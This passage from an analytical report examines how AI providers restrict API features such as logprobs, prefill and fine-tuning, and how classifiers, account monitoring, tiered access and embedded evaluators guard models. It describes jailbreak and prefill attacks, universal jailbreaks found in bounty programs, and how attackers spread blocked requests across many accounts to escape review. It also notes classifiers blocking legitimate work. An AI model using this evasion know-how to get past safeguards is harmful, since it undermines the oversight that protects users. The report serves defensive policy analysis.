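| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Linear probe, then a classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

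Most of the savings come from using less compute to check ordinary traffic. In the last system, the probe sends only about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage. Many false alarms are acceptable at the first stage because it passes exchanges on instead of refusing them. If the first system still added about 23.7% to the compute needed to run the model, the last one would add less than 1%.

The evidence on cost is stronger than the evidence that the last system is the hardest to attack. At the first system's rate, 198,000 requests would have turned up about 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities on average, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. Testers found eight in 993,000 requests across the three newer systems, compared with about 19 expected at the first system's rate, so the improvement over the first system is probably real. The comparison is imperfect because the systems guarded different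 models and the researchers changed the questions and rewards partway through. Expert testers outside the bounty program also found universal jailbreaks for the third system, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

Attacks that get past a classifier may still make the model less capable. Two attacks on the older design lowered Claude Opus 4's score on a difficult science test from 74.2% to 32.3% and 49%. The researchers expect that attackers could find methods that do less damage to the model's abilities.

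Even a very low refusal rate can mean that most refusals are mistakes. At 0.05%, the system would flag 500 of every million exchanges. If ten of the million were harmful, at least 490 of the flags would be false alarms. That many false alarms may be acceptable when a flag only stops one answer, but the flags would be a poor basis for closing accounts.

OpenAI also checks answers as the model writes them. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.6*, classifiers for cybersecurity and biology can pause an answer for several seconds while they review it, and they sometimes block legitimate work. Honest customers therefore face delays as well as refusals.

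### Patterns across requests and accounts

A caller who probes a classifier thousands of times may look harmless in any one exchange, so UK AISI advises providers to look for patterns across exchanges. The provider must then decide which requests belong together. Grouping them by account is the obvious choice, but one account can serve thousands of people through an application.

OpenAI asks developers of such applications to send a stable, privacy-preserving identifier for each user. Since June 2026, it has given developers a dashboard that shows blocked requests by identifier. This helps an honest developer find one abusive user among many, but it does little against an attacker with an API key, who can invent the identifiers. The provider therefore still has to judge the account as a whole.

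A simple threshold on blocked requests can flag honest accounts and miss attackers. Suppose a provider reviews every account with 20 blocked requests in a month. At a false alarm rate of 0.05%, an honest company that sends 100,000 requests would have about 50 blocked and would be reviewed. An attacker with 1,000 blocked requests spread over 60 accounts would have about 17 on each and escape review. The provider could use the share of requests that are blocked instead, which would spare the large company, but an attacker's account would also have a lower share if it carried harmless traffic.

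Linking the 60 accounts would solve this problem. Shared payment details, shared network addresses or very similar requests could suggest a link, but they can also connect strangers at the same university or customers who use the same software. Anthropic has reported distillation campaigns with thousands of fake accounts, so a provider can't assume that attacks spread across many accounts are rare.

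Privacy limits this kind of monitoring. To find a pattern over several weeks, the provider has to keep some record of what its customers sent, and some customers don't allow that. Keeping short-lived codes instead of the full text would reduce the problem but make detection less thorough. Comparing requests from different customers also risks the kind of leak between users that Debenedetti and colleagues found.

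### Identity checks and tiered access

Identity checks make each new account harder to open. An attacker who can easily open 60 accounts with different email addresses may find it much harder to pass as 60 separate companies. The checks also give the provider someone to hold responsible, though they can't show what a customer intends or stop a thief from using a stolen key.

Requiring full verification from every customer would turn many of them away, so providers have reserved it for their riskier services. OpenAI's Daybreak program for security work has two levels. Daybreak Blue gives approved defenders general-purpose models for work such as reviewing code and analysing malware. Daybreak Red requires separate approval and offers models trained specifically to reproduce and test attacks in authorized projects. OpenAI also limits GPT-6 Rosalind, its biology model, to approved organizations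 that use it for internal research. Anthropic offers Claude Mythos 5.2 only to organizations that have passed one of its verification programs, such as the one for cybersecurity.

Tiered access makes false alarms less of a problem, because a provider can use strict classifiers for the public and give verified professionals another way to do legitimate work. So far, providers have mostly tiered access to subjects and models, and verified customers don't necessarily get back an API feature that has been withdrawn. According to Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5.2 rejects prefills, just as the public Claude Fable 5.2 does. A provider could also tier access to features, for example by giving verified customers exact logprobs and everyone else rounded ones.

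### The features compared

The table gives the most suitable defence for each feature under the five questions. "Output checks" means classifiers that screen the finished or partial answer, including tool arguments and structured fields. A dash means there is no restriction to explain.

| Feature | Leak or control | Status in December 2026 | Provider's stated reason | Most suitable defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
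| Logprobs | Leak | Not on GPT-6.2 or Gemini 3 models; apparently still on some smaller GPT-6 models with reasoning off | None given | Rounding, short lists and query limits |
| Logit bias | Control; also leaks scores | OpenAI supports it on some models, and since 2024 it has not affected reported logprobs | None given publicly | A list of banned tokens |
| Prefill | Control | Anthropic's newest models reject it; Claude Haiku 4.5 still accepted it in November | Newer models follow instructions well enough without it | Removal, or output checks where it remains |
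| System prompt | Control | Open to API customers | – | Training on fixed rules, and output checks |
| Invented earlier answers | Control | OpenAI and Anthropic accept them | – | Stored or signed histories, and output checks |
| Temperature and top-p | Control | Anthropic tells developers to omit them on its newest models; OpenAI's GPT-6 models allow them only with reasoning off | No safety reason given | Fixed values, and tests with many tries |
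| Required output formats | Control | OpenAI and Anthropic offer them | – | A refusal signal outside the format, and output checks |
| Forced tool calls | Control | Claude Opus 5.5 and the newest Claude Fable models reject them | No safety reason given | Removal, or output checks |
| Fine-tuning | Control; also leaks training loss | OpenAI ends new jobs on 6 January 2027; Google and Amazon still offered it in May 2026 | Newer models need it less, and prompts are cheaper and faster | Audits of the finished model, and output checks |
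| Thinking blocks | Both | Anthropic ties them to the conversation on its newest models, for some or all accounts; OpenAI drops reasoning that follows an edit on GPT-6.2 | Protection against distillation | Binding to conversation, account and model |
| Refusal notices | Leak | Anthropic names the policy area and charges for some refusals | The charge is meant to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around safeguards | Monitoring across requests and accounts |
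| Size and timing of streamed replies | Leak | OpenAI pads messages by default, but this doesn't hide timing | Protection on untrusted networks | Padding with batching, or a constant sending rate |
| Prompt caches | Leak | OpenAI and Anthropic separated chat caches by organization when researchers tested them in 2024 | – | Separate caches for each customer |

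## What users, auditors and researchers lose

Most developers who asked for logprobs, wrote prefills or fine-tuned a model wanted their software to be more reliable or cheaper to run. When a provider withdraws one of these features, these developers have to rebuild part of their product. Customers and researchers also lose ways to find out what a service is doing, and the access providers give to a few chosen evaluators only partly makes up for this loss.

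### Work that removals interrupted

Developers can use logprobs to decide how far to trust an answer. For critical applications, Dong suggests accepting a label only if its probability is above a threshold such as 90%. Dong also averages the logprobs across a whole answer to estimate how well a set of documents supports it. In a demonstration with invented documents, the average was highest when the search had found the right document, so a developer could treat a low average as a sign that the search had failed.

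One developer in *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?* had used logprobs this way with GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, and had to stop after switching to GPT-5 mini. The developer asked for another way to score confidence, and the reply didn't suggest one. An obvious substitute is to ask the same question n times and count how often the model gives the same answer. If the true share is p, the typical error of that count is

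√(p × (1 − p) / n)

If a model gives a label with 90% probability, estimating that probability by repeating the question takes 100 answers to reach a standard error of 3 percentage points, while a logprob comes with a single answer. For a model that reasons before answering, repetition may still be the better measure, because it includes variation in the reasoning that the logprob of the final label leaves out.

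Users of Google's Gemini API lost access to logprobs with no time to prepare. In *Logprobs is not enabled for Gemini models*, a forum thread apparently from October 2025, developers reported that requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash that had worked the day before now returned an error. One looked for an announcement and found none. Another, who had relied on logprobs for almost a year, called Google's support for them "very, very inconsistent" because the feature kept moving between the company's two interfaces. A third found that logprobs still worked through Vertex AI, so at least some of these developers could regain access by switching.

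Anthropic removed prefilling from newer Claude models, which broke any program that relied on it and switched to one of them. Structured outputs can replace prefills for formatting, but developers who used a prefill to keep a fictional character consistent now have to rely on instructions, which the model may follow less exactly.

Fine-tuning lets a business train a small, cheap model to do one narrow job well instead of paying for a large one. OpenAI may be right that prompting a newer model is now cheaper for most customers. Customers who disagree can't take their fine-tuned models elsewhere because they never received the weights, but they can reuse their training files to start again on an open-weight model.

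When providers remove an API feature, researchers lose the experiments that depend on it. Li and colleagues could test whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept refusing after its reply was prefilled with a misleading opening, but the same test on Claude Opus 4.6 returns an error. Removing prefilling blocks that attack and also makes it harder for outsiders to tell whether the newer model's refusals go deeper than the first few tokens. That depth still matters for attacks that use output formats or invented histories. Outsiders can train GPT-4o only through OpenAI's fine-tuning endpoint, so Betley and colleagues could not have found emergent misalignment in it without that endpoint. Open-weight models are an unreliable substitute because the effect varied so much between models.

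### Checking a model from its text

Customers can't see which model a service is running. A company that hosts an open-weight model may store the weights at lower precision to save money, add a hidden statistical watermark to the text, or train the model further, without telling anyone. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) introduces a way to detect such changes from the text of the answers alone.

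The auditor sends the same prompts several times to the service and to a trusted copy of the model. The similarity of two answers is the number of positions at which they have the same token. The distance between the two sources is then

average similarity within the trusted answers + average similarity within the service's answers − 2 × average similarity between the two groups

Suppose that, on average, two of the trusted copy's answers to a prompt agree at 20 positions, two of the service's answers also agree at 20, and an answer from each source agree at 14. The distance is 20 + 20 − (2 × 14) = 12. If both sources ran the same model, answers from different sources would agree as often as answers from the same source, and the distance would be close to zero. To find how large a distance chance could produce, the auditor compares many pairs of samples drawn only from the trusted copy.

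Gao and colleagues tried this on five open-weight models, using 25 short Wikipedia passages as prompts and an average of ten answers to each. With a 5% false alarm rate, the test detected lower precision or a watermark 77.4% of the time in the median case. It was much less effective at detecting the mildest change, from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers. It detected fine-tuning more than half the time after only 42 training steps, even when the new training data was code and the test prompts were not. It was best at detecting a substituted model, catching every swap except those between some Llama models, which it caught about three times in four.

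The researchers then audited 31 commercial endpoints for four Llama models in the summer of 2024, for less than $1 each. Eleven gave answers that differed from those of Meta's released weights, and a 5% false alarm rate would explain only one or two of these. Some endpoints were further from Meta's version than an entirely different model would have been. Customers of the endpoints that differed were not getting quite the model they had chosen, though a difference doesn't prove that a provider was dishonest or even that its answers were worse.

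*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applies the same test to "shadow APIs", unofficial services that claim to sell access to well-known models. It covers eight model configurations at three services and combines the test with fingerprinting, which identifies a model by its characteristic answers. At one service, both methods showed that the models sold as GPT-4o mini and GPT-5 differed from the official ones. According to the paper, passing the test doesn't certify a service, because the test only covers the questions the auditor asked.

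For a closed model, auditors have to use the official API as the trusted copy, and they can check a reseller's model against it. To check OpenAI itself, they can only compare the API's current answers with earlier ones, which may reveal a change but can't show that the first model was the advertised one.

### What probabilities add

Logprobs make these checks far cheaper. Chauvin and colleagues' method needs only one output token per request, and they report that it can detect a single step of fine-tuning at about a thousandth of the cost of earlier methods, so a customer could afford to run it every hour. However, it doesn't work on models that return no logprobs, including the newest from OpenAI and Google.

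Finlayson and colleagues proposed a more informative check, based on the same property that let them estimate the width of gpt-3.5-turbo. A model's scores can fill only a limited space, and that space is different for every model. In tests on versions of Pythia-70M, a small open-weight model, saved during its training, a set of scores fitted only the space of the version that produced it. An auditor who recorded a model's space and later collected new scores could therefore tell what kind of change the provider had made.

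| Scores for the same prompt | Space that the scores fill | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Unchanged | No update |
| Changed | Unchanged | A new hidden prompt, or training that left the last layer alone |
| Changed | Changed in a few dimensions | Fine-tuning with LoRA, which makes a small, simple change to the weights |
| Changed | Changed throughout | Full fine-tuning |

The third row is speculative, and the researchers left it to future work. They also suggest that a company could use the method to check whether a rival is running a stolen copy of its model, though the rival could avoid detection with a little extra training.

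The researchers therefore argue that providers might deliberately keep the access that makes such checks possible. Customers mostly have to trust a provider's claim that a model changes only when it announces an update. A check that anyone can run would give them a reason to believe that claim. The researchers thought this benefit outweighed any known harm to providers.

The argument was stronger in early 2024 than it is now. The main secret at risk then was a model's width, but later studies used probabilities to recover many more hidden prompts. The check has also become much more expensive on OpenAI's models since the company stopped logit bias from affecting the reported logprobs. But detecting a change takes less information than mapping the whole space. A provider could return a short list of rounded logprobs and still let customers notice most model substitutions, though perhaps not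 a change as small as one step of fine-tuning. Customers would have to choose their own prompts, because a dishonest provider could recognize a fixed public set of prompts and answer them with the old model.

### Deep access for a few

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper et al., 2024) argues that auditors need far more than an API. Black-box access only lets them send inputs and read outputs. With access to the weights and internal activations, they can also run stronger attacks, look inside the model for the causes of its behavior, and fine-tune it to bring out hidden abilities. The paper says auditors should also see training data, documentation and the developer's own test results. By that standard, logprobs and prefills are small improvements on black-box access, and keeping them would not be enough for a serious audit.

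Providers can reply that they could give auditors all this access without giving it to the public. Casper's team had already proposed safeguards for sharing access securely. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), which Casper co-wrote, develops the idea and recommends placing evaluators inside AI companies, much as inspectors work inside banks and nuclear plants. It says that most outside evaluations have tested models through an API, which reveals little about how a company monitors and contains the models it uses internally. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) adds that tests of a finished model come too late to catch problems that arise during development.

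Providers can also give evaluators API features that ordinary customers don't get. In June 2026, the nonprofit evaluator METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol with access to the model's raw reasoning and to a "railfree" version, which apparently lacked the usual safeguards. METR had signed a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve its report.

Anthropic's newer arrangement gives METR more freedom. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, Anthropic announced that a METR team would get employee-like access. It said it could not publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it would help malicious actors or was commercially sensitive. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the six evaluators have company equipment and can use roughly the same internal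 tools as Anthropic's own risk teams. Anthropic can't veto their findings but can require redactions in certain categories and decides what belongs in them. Сизов's *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026) gives customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture as examples. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

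OpenAI announced agreements with four evaluators in November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The evaluators publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, had promised employee-level access in September. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements but says they fall short of that promise. Announcements from two of the evaluators, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, describe narrower terms than METR has at Anthropic.

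| Evaluator at OpenAI | Access | Particular limits or conditions |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Saved versions and monitoring records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | The first phase covers only that run |
| Apollo Research | Six people for four months, with agreed limits on what they can see | Can't publish what employees tell them unless OpenAI confirms it or they can establish it independently |
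| Transluce | Six weeks with a handful of models, their raw reasoning and selected internal tests | Can't publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | Model internals, for monitoring and debugging training | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers, but will publish some findings |

Transluce says its access is not "employee-like". OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides on requests for more access, though Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Transluce's complete findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

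### What the public gets to see

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, was an early test of Anthropic's terms. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and describe which important evidence was missing. This is better than publishing nothing, and it largely meets Charnock and colleagues' recommendation that evaluators tell readers when a redaction matters.

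But METR also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert might have read it differently. The reply to Casper's argument therefore only partly succeeds. A few auditors can now see far more than any API would show them, but everyone else has to trust their judgment without being able to check it.

Academics without an agreement are the clearest losers, because a professor who doubts METR's conclusions can't repeat its work. Irene Solaiman, policy chief of Hugging Face, pointed out in October that reproducing a test may require a model's weights. OpenAI is giving 100,000 academic researchers free access to ChatGPT's most advanced models, but a chat subscription doesn't include weights or training records.

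Independent researchers also choose their own questions. Finlayson's university team studied gpt-3.5-turbo without an invitation and with little money. OpenAI's first embedded assessments concentrate on alignment and safeguards during training and internal use, and they may never cover what a customer can do with an output format. They also don't help a business check whether its requests still go to the same model. Providers could give verified academics some of the withdrawn features, as they already give verified security professionals special models, but the evaluator agreements don't include this.

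### The open-weight objection

Critics can also argue that these restrictions achieve little. Anyone can download a capable open-weight model, read its logprobs, write its prefills and fine-tune it, and such models still comply with most harmful requests under prefill attacks. On this view, removing a feature from an API inconveniences honest customers, while attackers switch to another model.

The best open-weight models are some months behind the strongest commercial ones, so an attacker who wants help that only the strongest can give still has to get past their safeguards. Restricting API features protects most where the newest models can do something dangerous that older ones can't. It protects very little against requests that almost any model can fulfill, such as writing an abusive message.

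Commercial and open-weight models also expose people to different attackers. A commercial API offers the strongest models to anyone with a payment card, without expensive hardware or technical skill, but the provider can screen requests and close accounts. Someone who runs an open-weight model privately avoids those controls but needs the equipment and knowledge to run it. Hosting companies narrow this gap. Gao and colleagues note that most people who use Llama 3.1 405B have to rent access because of its size, and some hosts also offer prefilling and logprobs. Restrictions on commercial models therefore mainly hinder unskilled attackers and those who need the newest capabilities, and do little to stop a skilled group that can manage with an older model.

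The objection also applies only to harmful answers. Attackers can't get another company's hidden reasoning or another customer's prompt by switching to an open-weight model, because the model doesn't contain them. If competitors could freely collect that reasoning, they could also use it to improve open-weight models, and the gap in capability would shrink faster.

Removing prefilling from a commercial model prevents much less harm once open-weight models match that model's capabilities. The provider could then restore prefilling, at least for researchers, at little extra risk.
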